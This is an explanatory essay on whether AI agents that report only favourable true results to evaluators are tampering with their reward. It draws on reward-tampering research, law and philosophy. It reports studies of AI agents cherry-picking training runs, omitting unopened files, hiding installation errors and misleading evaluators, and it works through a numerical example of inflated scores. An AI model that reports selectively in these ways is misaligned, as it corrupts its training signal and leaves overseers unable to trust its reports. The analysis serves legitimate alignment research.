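# Selective presentation of true information to evaluators: when does it count as tampering with reward?

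## How a true report can mislead the evaluator who sets the reward

Selective presentation means influencing someone's judgement using only true statements, by choosing which facts to report or how to word them. Advertisers and barristers do this routinely. It is a concern in AI safety because developers often train an AI system by scoring what it does, and the score may come from a person or another AI model with little to go on except the system's own account. Such a system can raise its score by reporting selectively, without lying or doing better work. It is not obvious whether this is tampering with the score or just part of reporting, since every report leaves something out.

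### Reward and tampering

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a system (the agent) takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that high-reward actions become more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the points scored. No such formula exists for a research summary or a large piece of software, so developers use an evaluator, a person or model whose judgement of the agent's work sets its reward. Sometimes the evaluator's verdict is the reward. Sometimes developers collect many verdicts, train a second model to predict them, and use that model's output as the reward.

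Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how an agent can interfere with its reward process. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. The reward process produces the observed reward. It typically includes a reward function (usually a computer program that turns information about the world into a number) and a mechanism that collects the information, and it may include a way for users to update the function. When an evaluator sets the reward, the process also includes what the evaluator sees and believes. Tampering means influencing the reward process in a way that breaks the conditions under which reward was meant to track the intended task.

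In reward function tampering, the agent changes the reward function itself. The paper's example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the function starts out rewarding rocks by mistake, and a visit to a simulated user would correct it. Other tiles flip the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. The designers assume that the agent will neither avoid the user nor step on those tiles. But an agent that simply maximises observed reward uses the tiles to set both values to +1, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

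In reward function input tampering, the agent corrupts the information the reward function receives but leaves the function itself unchanged. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. In their grid version, the agent in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens.

A misleading report can resemble tampering with the reward function's input or with the function itself, depending on the set-up. If the evaluator's verdict is the reward, the evaluator acts as the reward function and the report is its input. If the verdict trains a reward model, a misled evaluator's verdict is bad training data, and Everitt and colleagues class interference with such data as a way of tampering with the function.

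Whether a selective report counts as tampering or as reward gaming affects how developers can fix the problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on learned models of what users want, distinguishes the two. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that mistakenly gives high reward to undesired behaviour, so developers can in principle fix it by improving the reward model. Tampering bypasses or changes the reward model, so a better model may not help. The agenda lists the parts an agent might interfere with: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observation the model uses, its code, and the machine register that holds the reward. A selective report could reach the feedback or the observation without the agent changing the code. The border between gaming and tampering is blurred, however, and Everitt and colleagues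 describe input tampering as a kind of gaming.

### Why selection is a hard case

A reward function that relies on a camera has only a partial view of the world, and that view changes as the agent moves. Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to change the relationship between the world and the camera image, as it does when it turns its head. They count a change as tampering only when it takes that relationship "beyond its intended range of variation".

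Suppose the function subtracts a point for every rock in view, and the agent turns its head until no rocks are in the picture. Every pixel is still accurate. The designers permit the agent to turn its head, but it did so to avoid losing points. Whether this falls outside the intended range depends on what the designers intended, and they may never have considered it. The definition of function tampering also depends on the designers' intentions. Everitt and colleagues point out that a standard description of an environment and its rewards is not enough to determine whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. One also has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and what conditions the designers were relying on.

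An agent that writes a report chooses what the evaluator sees. Designers who ask for a report expect a summary, so they intend some selection, and an agent that pasted in every log file would be doing the job badly. They presumably do not intend the agent to select information based on what the evaluator will like, though both kinds of selection can produce the same sentence.

Tampering may work through people's minds, without anyone breaking into anything. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". If this is true, and the algorithms are intended to serve useful content, the researchers regard it as tampering by systems already in use.

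Reports also lack a safeguard that exists when the agent and the reward function share observations, such as a camera feed. An agent that corrupts shared observations loses information it may need. Everitt and colleagues note that this disincentive disappears when the two have different observations, which leaves a stronger net incentive to tamper. An agent that writes a report is in that position because it has seen all its results and loses nothing when the evaluator sees only some of them.

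### Cherry-picking, omission and framing

Cherry-picking means choosing favourable results from a larger set of comparable ones. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) describes a case from InnovationEval, in which the research organisation Epoch AI studied how far AI agents can automate AI research. Agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow.

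Designers can also build cherry-picking into a system without meaning to. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers about them. They took five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed the order of the test scores while leaving the training and validation scores alone, so that the best candidate had the worst test score. When choosing a candidate for the paper, both systems' internal reward mechanisms favoured strong test scores even where the training and validation scores were weak.

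Omission means leaving out a fact that would change how the evaluator reads the rest. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the test data, which put the theoretical ceiling on accuracy at 70%. One system reported 71% without disclosing in its paper that it had used only a subset of the data.

Omission is common in ordinary office work too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve current models sets of files to review. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened, on a lenient count that needed only one distinctive line from a file to treat it as opened. Of these incomplete reviews, 27.5% left the gap unmentioned without explicitly claiming full coverage. A larger share, 52.8%, explicitly claimed full coverage, which is a false statement and so falls outside selective presentation.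 The mix varied widely between models. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 54 of its 82 incomplete reviews and made a false claim in 8, while Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 36 of its 61 and never merely left the gap unmentioned.

Framing changes the evaluator's judgement through wording, order or emphasis while the reported facts stay the same. An agent that discloses ten test results, five good and five bad, can write that the program passed half its checks or that it failed half. A perfect reasoner with all ten results would draw the same conclusion either way, so framing works only on evaluators who reason imperfectly. Cherry-picking and omission can mislead even a perfect reasoner if they are wrong about how the agent chose what to report.

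A report can also mislead by giving a real number the wrong label. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents and found that about four in five of the unsupported claims used values that existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. These claims are false, so they are misreporting rather than selective presentation.

All three kinds of selective presentation follow the process that the designers intended. The agent acts and reports on what it did, the report shapes the evaluator's belief, and the belief determines the reward. An agent that rewrites its score skips most of these steps, which gives an investigator something to find, whereas a selective report goes through all of them in order. Forbidding the agent to influence the evaluator's belief would not help, because a report is meant to influence that belief.

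### Three passes out of ten

In a hypothetical example, an agent has written a program that is either sound or faulty, and the evaluator initially thinks the two are equally likely. The program goes through ten independent checks. A sound program passes each check with probability 0.9, and a faulty one with probability 0.5. This program passes five and fails five. The agent truthfully tells the evaluator that the program passed checks 2, 5 and 9, and says nothing about the rest.

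The evaluator should update on the report using its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of receiving this report if the program is sound divided by the probability of receiving it if the program is faulty. If the evaluator starts from even odds and the ratio is L, the probability that the program is sound becomes L/(1 + L).

Suppose the evaluator assumes the three checks are a random sample. A sound program passes three given checks with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and a faulty one with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5.83, which makes the evaluator 85% confident that the program is sound.

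Suppose instead the evaluator knows that the agent looked at all ten results and picked three passes to show, as it would have done whenever it had at least three. The evaluator then learns only that there were at least three passes. This is almost certain if the program is sound. If the program is faulty, 56 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of results contain fewer than three passes, so the probability of at least three is 968/1,024, or 0.945. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.06, and the evaluator's belief that the program is sound rises only slightly, to 51%.

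An evaluator who sees all ten results multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for each pass and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for each failure. Five passes and five failures multiply the odds by 1.8⁵ × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.006, which results in a belief of 0.6%.

| What the evaluator has, or thinks it has | Likelihood ratio (sound : faulty) | Belief that the program is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks sampled at random, all passes | 5.83 | 85% |
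| Three passes that the agent picked from ten results | 1.06 | 51% |
| All ten results, five passes and five failures | 0.006 | 0.6% |

If the reward equals the evaluator's belief, the agent earns 0.85 from a trusting evaluator for a program that would earn 0.006 if the agent showed all its findings. The 85% and 51% figures differ only in what the evaluator assumes about the reporting rule, the rule by which an agent chooses which findings to show.

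The example closely resembles a coin puzzle in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007). *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) works out the figures. A coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. If the speaker would have reported those three flips however they landed, a listener who began at even odds should be 89% confident that the coin favours heads. But if the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the listener should be only 6% confident.

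The listener in the 6% case can work out the result of every flip, because under that rule silence about a flip means tails. The evaluator in the program example cannot do this. The agent shows three passes whether it has three or ten, so its silence about the other seven checks reveals almost nothing. An evaluator who knows the reporting rule avoids the 85% error but still ends up far from 0.6%.

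Grünwald and Halpern give the general condition in *Updating Probabilities*. Updating on a reported fact while ignoring how the report came about gives the right answer only if the speaker was equally likely to report that fact in every possible situation where it is true. The agent's report doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the agent picks three of its passes at random. If the program passed only checks 2, 5 and 9, the agent has to report those three, but if it passed all ten, the agent can choose from 120 sets of three. The agent is therefore 120 times as likely to name checks 2, 5 and 9 when they are the only passes as when all ten checks passed. Because this report is more likely when there are few passes, it loses nearly all of the support that three passes would otherwise give.

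The problem grows with the amount of material to select from. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In ten thousand flips it will still produce about a hundred tails, and someone who reports only the tails can use them to persuade a trusting listener that the coin favours tails. A capable agent on a long task also generates many results to select from.

There are four main answers to whether the agent in the program example has tampered with its reward. Under the truth-based criterion it has not, because influence is legitimate if every statement is true. Under the belief-based criterion, influence is illegitimate if it leaves the evaluator with false or less accurate beliefs, as it does when the evaluator ends up at 85%. Under the path-based criterion, the agent has tampered if it gained reward through a causal route it should have had no incentive to use. Work on path-specific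 objectives (training goals that count only some of the routes from action to reward) makes this idea precise. The fourth answer accepts one-sided reports if an opponent can tell the evaluator what the agent left out, as in debate, where two AI systems argue before a judge.

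## The view that true statements are legitimate influence

The truth-based criterion rests on the claim that designers who let an evaluator's judgement set the reward relied on the agent to make true statements and on the evaluator to handle the rest. An agent that shows only its best results therefore meets the criterion, provided it didn't invent them.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, make the most detailed case for holding AI systems to a standard of truth. They discuss AI speech in general rather than reward. They want AI systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes not using true statements to mislead. But they think this goal is too vague to enforce, so they propose a narrower standard that covers only false statements.

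### Checking statements instead of effects

One alternative would be to forbid falsehoods that cause damage. Evans and colleagues object that an investigator would have to trace a statement's effects long after it was made, and would miss people who never found out they were deceived. Another alternative would be to require systems to be honest, meaning that they assert only what they believe. Investigators would then need to know what a system believes, and a developer could evade the rule by building a system too opaque to read. A system rewarded in training for both honesty and a convenient falsehood would also have an incentive to believe the falsehood, since it could then earn both rewards.

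A system is truthful if every statement it makes is true. Judging this requires only comparing its statements with the world, without considering what the system or its listener believes.

Since nobody knows every truth, the working standard is to avoid negligent falsehoods. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. Evans and colleagues give the example of a system that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB band. The claim is negligent if almost all other AI systems selling hats would have said something much closer to the truth, or said they didn't know.

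Checking whether an agent's report on its own work is true is often easier than judging the report by its effect. If the agent writes that its program passed check 5, a second program can look up check 5 in the log, regardless of who will read the report or what they will conclude. The report's effect, however, depends on the evaluator. In the ten-check example, the three reported passes left the evaluator at 51% or 85%, depending only on what it assumed about the reporting rule. Whether the same report broke a rule about effects could therefore depend on which evaluator read it.

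Some current detection work has a similarly narrow scope. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train probes (classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to detect statements the model believes to be false, and explicitly exclude those that are misleading but true.

### Every report selects

The second argument for the criterion is that banning selection would effectively ban reporting. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a forum post, claims that people always choose their words partly for reasons other than informing the listener. Even someone who says only true things is more likely to mention the ones that make them look good. If that were tampering, most reports from employees to their managers would be tampering too. But the same observation also counts against the criterion, because a rule that people can follow while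 constantly slanting what they say does not protect listeners much.

To forbid only bad selection, designers would need some idea of what a neutral selection looks like, and on many questions there isn't an agreed one. Evans and colleagues mention the effect of minimum wage laws on unemployment, where people can hold contradictory views without making any obvious error. Giving each side equal space in a summary already implies a judgment about how strong the two sides are. Similarly, two careful engineers condensing a week of log files into a page would probably leave out different things.

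Evans and colleagues avoid settling such questions by allowing a system to say almost anything with suitable caveats. It can even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it adds that almost every scientist disagrees. Their standard also almost never requires a system to volunteer information, since it can always stay silent. They point out that a system that says nothing is perfectly truthful, so developers must also aim for usefulness.

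In the ten-check case, however, a writer can easily be neutral by reporting that five checks passed and five failed. People who disagree about the best summary of a difficult subject can still agree that some summaries are bad. The argument from neutrality supports the truth-based criterion much better for open-ended research reports than for test results.

### Is misleading better than lying?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is less wrong to deceive someone with a truth than with a lie. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, slides for a talk on misleading statistics, Jennifer Saul (2021) defines a lie as a statement the speaker knows to be false and makes in order to deceive, and a deliberately misleading statement as a true one the speaker intends to produce a false belief. Her example of a lie is "I'm an expert on statistics", and her misleading version is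 "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel".

In a 1997 article, Jonathan Adler defended a moral difference between lying and misleading. Barber (2019) recounts one of Adler's examples in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*. Larry asks Mark where Laura is, not knowing that Mark and Laura have just separated. Mark truthfully answers that she is away on business. Adler thinks such tactful evasion is less objectionable than a lie, and useful because it lets people avoid an awkward disclosure without saying anything false.

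Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, rejects the general claim that misleading is morally better than lying. In Barber's account, Saul argues that the distinction can matter only if lying and misleading differ in outcome, motive or method. In matched cases, the listener ends up with the same false belief and the speaker wanted that result, so only the method differs. Saul thinks this matters no more than whether an attacker used a knife or a gun. Someone who feels a need to deceive might therefore just as well lie, except in certain special contexts.

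Barber replies that method sometimes does matter. Stealing a neighbour's bicycle is worse than asking for it, even if the bicycle ends up in the same place, because stealing violates a norm on which ownership depends. Seana Shiffrin similarly argues that lying damages the reliable communication people need to deal with one another morally. Barber accepts this but thinks it also applies to false hints. He proposes a middle category, dishonesty, which covers stating or openly hinting at something one knows to be untrue. Whether the three-pass report is dishonest in this sense depends on whether the agent intended the evaluator to recognise a hint that the program was sound. That is hard to establish for an AI system, and Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness partly to avoid such questions.

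If Saul is right, the truth-based criterion can't rest on a general moral difference between lying and misleading, but it can still have a practical basis. Barber reports Jonathan Webber's argument that a speaker caught lying loses credibility both for what they say and for what they imply, while a speaker caught misleading may lose it only for what they imply. Barber doesn't think this makes lying more blameworthy. However, an evaluator cares less about blame than about what it can still rely on. If an agent misleads but never lies, the evaluator can question it and trust its explicit answers. This is a good reason to insist on truth first, but it doesn't show that misleading reports are legitimate.

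### Who is responsible for the inference?

Defenders of the criterion can also say that the evaluator is responsible for what it infers. Barber describes a guest who has an unshakeable belief that all philosophers are obnoxious. Someone who wants him to stay away from a party truthfully tells him that the host is a charming philosopher. Because of his prejudice, the guest wrongly concludes that the host is obnoxious, and Barber thinks the guest is responsible for that conclusion.

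US perjury law places a similar burden on the questioner. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a witness whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The witness replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, and didn't mention his own former account. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a literally true but unresponsive answer is not perjury, even if the witness meant to mislead, because the questioner is responsible for asking precisely enough. Barber calls this "a peculiar concession" and sees no clear reason to excuse witnesses who are dishonest without lying.

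*Better lie*, a philosophy article that opposes Adler's view, claims that misleading is generally worse than lying because it exploits a greater trust. Both require the listener to accept what was said, but misleading also requires the listener to assume that the speaker is cooperating and work out what the speaker must have meant.

The evaluator in the ten-check case is closer to this listener than to the prejudiced party guest. It takes three passes as good news because people who report test results normally try to give a fair picture. It would bear more of the responsibility if it knew that its verdict set the agent's reward and could ask about the other seven checks. *Bronston* depends on a questioner who can ask again, which an evaluator that receives a finished report and returns a score cannot do. Saul also treats testimony as special, since, as Barber notes, she allows that lying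 under oath can be worse than misleading under oath.

### Asking what was left out

Evans and colleagues propose using further questions to deal with misleading truths, a procedure they call truthfulness amplification. A user who suspects that a truthful system is being selective might ask it whether a day of their own research would lead them to a very different view. The system must then admit the problem, tell a detectable lie or refuse to answer. Evans and colleagues hope that users would treat a refusal as suspicious.

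The procedure would work well on the ten-check report. The evaluator could ask how many checks the agent ran and how many failed, and an agent bound to tell the truth would have to answer ten and five, or decline. The evaluator doesn't need to suspect anything specific, because it could also ask Adler's all-purpose closing question, mentioned by Barber, of whether the speaker knows of any other relevant facts. The answer to that question is harder to verify, because the agent can claim that it didn't consider the failures relevant, whereas the number of failed checks is in the log.

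Questions about the agent's motives are even harder to answer. Evans and colleagues note that, without reliable tools for inspecting a system, people can judge its statements about itself only from indirect evidence, which will often be insufficient. An evaluator would do better to ask for the omitted results than to ask why the agent left them out.

Amplification also requires questioning a system that knows enough to answer and will do so. If the training process scores reports without asking questions, the truth-based criterion allows full reward for the three-pass report and for every other kind of selective presentation. Evans and colleagues expect AI to get better at misleading people without breaking any fixed truthfulness rule, and suggest that standards should become more demanding over time.

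### Truth plus completeness

The natural repair is to require completeness as well, so that a speaker may not leave out a fact the listener needs to avoid being misled by what the speaker did say. US securities law has such a rule. Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits, in connection with buying or selling securities, both untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts necessary to keep the "statements made" from being misleading.

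In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how far the second part goes. Macquarie owned a subsidiary that stored liquid commodities, including a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a regulation capping the sulphur content of shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the regulation in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for heavy fuel oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that a separate regulation, Item 303, had required Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect its income.

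The Court ruled unanimously that a failure to disclose information does not by itself support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), even where another regulation requires the disclosure. A claimant has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The rule covers half-truths, which are true as far as they go but omit critical qualifying information, but not pure omissions, where a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning.

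By analogy, the three-pass report looks like a half-truth, because the agent chose to speak about the checks but left out the five failures. A completeness rule would therefore prohibit this cherry-picking, which the truth-based criterion allows.

But the agent could respond by not mentioning the checks. If the report describes only what the program is for, it makes no claim about testing, so there is nothing for the failures to qualify. An evaluator that draws no conclusion from this omission stays at its initial 50%. If the reward equals the evaluator's belief, the agent gets 0.5, less than the 0.85 it could get from the half-truth but far more than the 0.006 for showing everything. Whether evaluators can learn to be sceptical of such omissions is a separate question.

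Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 also creates liability for pure omissions, when a registration statement leaves out a material fact that the law requires it to contain. Designers could likewise require an agent to report the result of every check it ran. Compliance would remain easy to verify, since a program can compare the report with the log without considering the reader. But this rule covers only the kinds of facts that designers thought to require, and an agent on a long research task will find many things they did not foresee.

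The half-truth rule is more flexible, but it is doubtful whether it is still a truth-based criterion. A statement is misleading only if it would lead someone to believe something false, so the rule depends on some account of what a reader would infer. The law firm Kramer Levin, in *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split*, notes that the Court declined to say when a half-truth might be misleading.

A defender could reply that even the plain criterion needs a reader, since words have to be interpreted before anyone can check them. Evans and colleagues accept this. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest by volume, and they would weight each reading by how likely a listener is to adopt it. But deciding what a sentence claims is different from deciding what someone will conclude from it. As Barber explains, Saul draws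 the line by asking whether the sentence needs context to be true or false at all. A child who says "I've finished" when asked about homework has said that he has finished his homework, because the sentence is incomplete until context supplies what he finished. "The program passed checks 2, 5 and 9" is complete on its own, so any suggestion about the other seven checks is not part of what the agent said. Barber doubts that anyone can draw this line robustly. If it can be drawn, the half-truth rule goes beyond judging what a sentence claims to judging what someone will conclude from it.

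Designers could limit the damage by fixing an imaginary reader in advance, so that nobody has to model the actual evaluator, but the verdict then depends on which reader they choose. The agent's report misleads a reader who takes the three checks for a random sample. A reader who assumes that agents always show their best results learns almost nothing from the report but isn't misled by it. If the agent added that it had picked three passes from ten results, the first reader would be in the same position as the second, and the report would arguably satisfy the half-truth rule while still concealing five failures.

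## The view that the evaluator's resulting beliefs decide

A rule against half-truths already depends on what a reader would infer. Under the belief-based criterion, whether influence counts as tampering depends only on how accurate the evaluator's beliefs end up, not on whether the agent used a lie, a true statement or silence. The reason is that when an evaluator's verdict sets the reward, a mistaken belief produces a mistaken reward, however the evaluator came to hold it. The hard part is deciding what to compare the evaluator's beliefs with.

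### Reading belief and intention off behaviour

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors define deception without mentioning whether any message is true. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restate the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the proposition, and S does not share that belief.

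Belief and intention are defined here only by behaviour, so nobody has to settle whether an AI system has a mind. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. It intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome was its reason for choosing its policy (the rule by which it acts) over some alternative. The test is whether the agent would have been willing to use the alternative if the outcome had been certain to happen anyway. If so, it intended the outcome.

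Sahbane and colleagues use a small war game as an example. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its strength and chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. A weak signaller gains 1 point by retreating and 2 by avoiding an attack. The target attacks only signallers that retreat, so a weak signaller defends and is not attacked. The target then acts as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, so it has a false belief, although neither player has said anything, true or false. The weak signaller intentionally caused the target not to attack, because it would have retreated if the target were certain not to attack anyway.

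The three-pass report from the ten-check example also meets the definition, if the evaluator can only accept or reject programs and accepts at 85%. The evaluator acts as though it had observed that the program was sound, and it would have rejected a program it had observed to be faulty. The agent intended the acceptance if it would have been willing to show all ten results had acceptance been certain. The agent doesn't believe that the program is sound, for the slightly odd reason that its behaviour doesn't depend on whether the program is sound. It would have shown three passes either way.

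The definition fits less well when the evaluator returns a score. An evaluator that had observed a sound program would award 1, so one that awards 0.85 is not, strictly speaking, acting as though it had seen a sound program. The agent still collects an inflated reward. For scores, the definition needs to measure how wrong the evaluator is, rather than apply a yes-or-no test of false belief.

Sahbane and colleagues also built the definition into training. Their algorithm tests a candidate policy in every situation in the game and keeps it only if it never deceives. In two toy games, the agent learned the best honest policy. But neither game had more than six situations, and the researchers had fixed the target's behaviour in advance. The method would be much harder to apply to an evaluator who reads reports on software.

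### Dropping intention

An intention requirement fits trained systems poorly, because training that rewards whatever pleases an evaluator could produce misleading reports without any plan to mislead. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) makes this objection to accounts of manipulation based on trickery, which miss manipulation that emerges from a system's automated behaviour. Fallis and Lewis (2017) point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that a definition requiring intention also excludes fireflies and butterflies, which have evolved to mislead predators or prey.

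Some researchers keep the requirement. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information in order to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, drop it. Under their functional definition, a signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

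- The receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain.
- The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes, allowing for limits on its reasoning.
- The receiver's belief conflicts with the signaller's belief.

The signal can be an omission. The three-pass report qualifies because the evaluator's score of 0.85 benefits the agent and is reasonable only for someone with less information than the agent has. An evaluator who is 85% confident would reasonably give that score, but someone with the agent's information should be only 0.6% confident.

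The two definitions can disagree when the agent's own belief is wrong. About one sound program in 670 passes exactly five checks. If this program is one of them, the evaluator is right that it is sound, so there is no deception under the definition by Ward and his co-authors. There is still deception under the functional definition, because the evaluator's belief conflicts with the agent's. The functional definition seems better suited to reward, since the evaluator was right only by luck.

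A definition of deception that doesn't require intention needs another way to exclude mistakes that happen to help the agent. Chen and colleagues propose three observable signs: the signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the signaller grows, it recurs in similar contexts, and experiments show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. Investigators can't observe the first two signs in a single report, so they would need to look at many reports from the same agent.

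Martínez objects in *Deception as Cooperation* that functional theories class some perfectly cooperative communication as deceptive. A one-line summary may be an example. It has to describe many different outcomes in the same few words, so it will sometimes leave the reader too optimistic, even if the reader asked for one line and both sides want the same thing. A definition based only on effects and benefits needs some way to account for such cases.

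### How far the evaluator overestimates

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, measure how much an evaluator overestimates an agent's return (total reward). They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of an agent's behaviour and the agent trains on their preferences. In their model, the evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the agent by the return expected under that belief. The overestimation error is this expected return minus the true return, or zero if the evaluator did not overestimate. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error is larger and it also looks better to the evaluator.

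In one example, the agent has to install Nvidia graphics drivers and CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The evaluator reads a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, skip it, or install it with a setting that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of hidden failures, their feedback will train the agent to discard error messages.

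The opposite fault is overjustification, where the agent reduces the evaluator's underestimation but does worse at the task. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that any policy RLHF leads to that looks best to the evaluator but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees.

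Overjustification matters for the belief-based criterion because an agent can leave the evaluator with very accurate beliefs and still waste everyone's time. Informing the evaluator as fully as possible therefore isn't always good.

Lang and colleagues base the term "deceptive" on a definition by Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), who define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Their own model leaves out what the agent tells the evaluator, since observations depend only on the state of the environment. Applying their measure to a written report therefore extends it, though in a natural way. If a sound program is worth 1 and a faulty one 0, the three-pass report leads a trusting evaluator to overestimate a faulty program by 0.85.

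### Less accurate than what?

Whether the report made things worse depends on the baseline. The evaluator who read it overestimated the faulty program by 0.85, but an evaluator who had read nothing would already overestimate a faulty program by 0.5.

Squared error makes the comparison easier. It is the squared difference between the probability the evaluator gives to the program being sound and the true value, which is 1 for a sound program and 0 for a faulty one. The table assumes the program is faulty.

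| What the evaluator has read | Belief that the program is sound | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.25 |
| Three passes, taken for a random sample | 85% | 0.73 |
| Three passes, known to be the agent's pick | 51% | 0.26 |
| All ten results | 0.6% | Near zero |

One baseline is what the evaluator believed before it read the report. According to *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, a forum post, the philosopher Brian Skyrms uses this baseline and counts a signal as misleading if it lowers the probability the receiver gives to the true state or raises the probability it gives to a false one. By this test, the report clearly misleads the trusting evaluator and misleads the informed one only slightly.

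Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, use the same baseline for simulated conversations, such as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house. They measure how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth at the end of the conversation than at the start. Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deception, and their ratings correlated more strongly with this measure (0.788) than with a count of false statements (0.609). This is some evidence that people judge deception more by its effect on the listener's beliefs than by whether the statements were true, although the sample is small.

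The prior-belief baseline is weak at detecting pure omission. In Abdulhai and colleagues' formal model, the listener believes most of what it hears and infers nothing from what the speaker leaves out. An agent that says nothing about its checks leaves such a listener's beliefs unchanged, so it passes this test, just as it passes a rule against half-truths.

The stricter full-information benchmark is the belief the evaluator would hold after seeing everything relevant that the agent saw, which here is 0.6%. The three-pass report leaves the evaluator far from that belief under either reading, and so does silence. A summary can still meet the benchmark, which compares beliefs rather than amounts of information. For example, "Five checks passed and five failed" omits which checks failed but still brings the evaluator to 0.6%. This partly answers the complaint that a ban on selection would ban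 reporting. The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) similarly exempt answers that abbreviate, omit irrelevant details or openly decline to disclose something.

A third option is to compare the evaluator with a competent one who reads the same report and knows how agents choose what to show. That reader reaches a probability of 51%. Of the trusting evaluator's error, the part from 51% to 85% comes from misreading the report, and the part from 0.6% to 51% comes from what the agent withheld.

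In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposes that a statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. This test seems to combine the last two baselines. How demanding it is depends on how much information and skill the semi-ideal conditions include.

If competence is the only baseline, an agent can withhold a lot without misleading anyone. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, raises this problem using the example of a predator that imitates its prey's mating signal after the prey have learned to allow for the imitation. The post quotes Fallis and Lewis, who accept that the signal is then not misleading, since not all sneaky behaviour counts as deception.

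Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They prove that a person who knows an assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs even if the assistant suppresses observations. (Beliefs are calibrated if, for example, things believed with 51% confidence turn out true 51% of the time.) The suppression only makes the person less certain, so the researchers call it "interference" instead of deception.

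Calibration isn't enough to protect the reward. An informed evaluator who always starts from even odds gives 0.51 to sound and faulty programs alike, so the agent gains nothing by writing a sound one. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would judge its average performance correctly, but they call this case unrealistic. The full-information benchmark is therefore the most useful of the three for deciding whether the reward still tracks the task, though it also has trouble with some cases.

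### Selection that leads to a true conclusion

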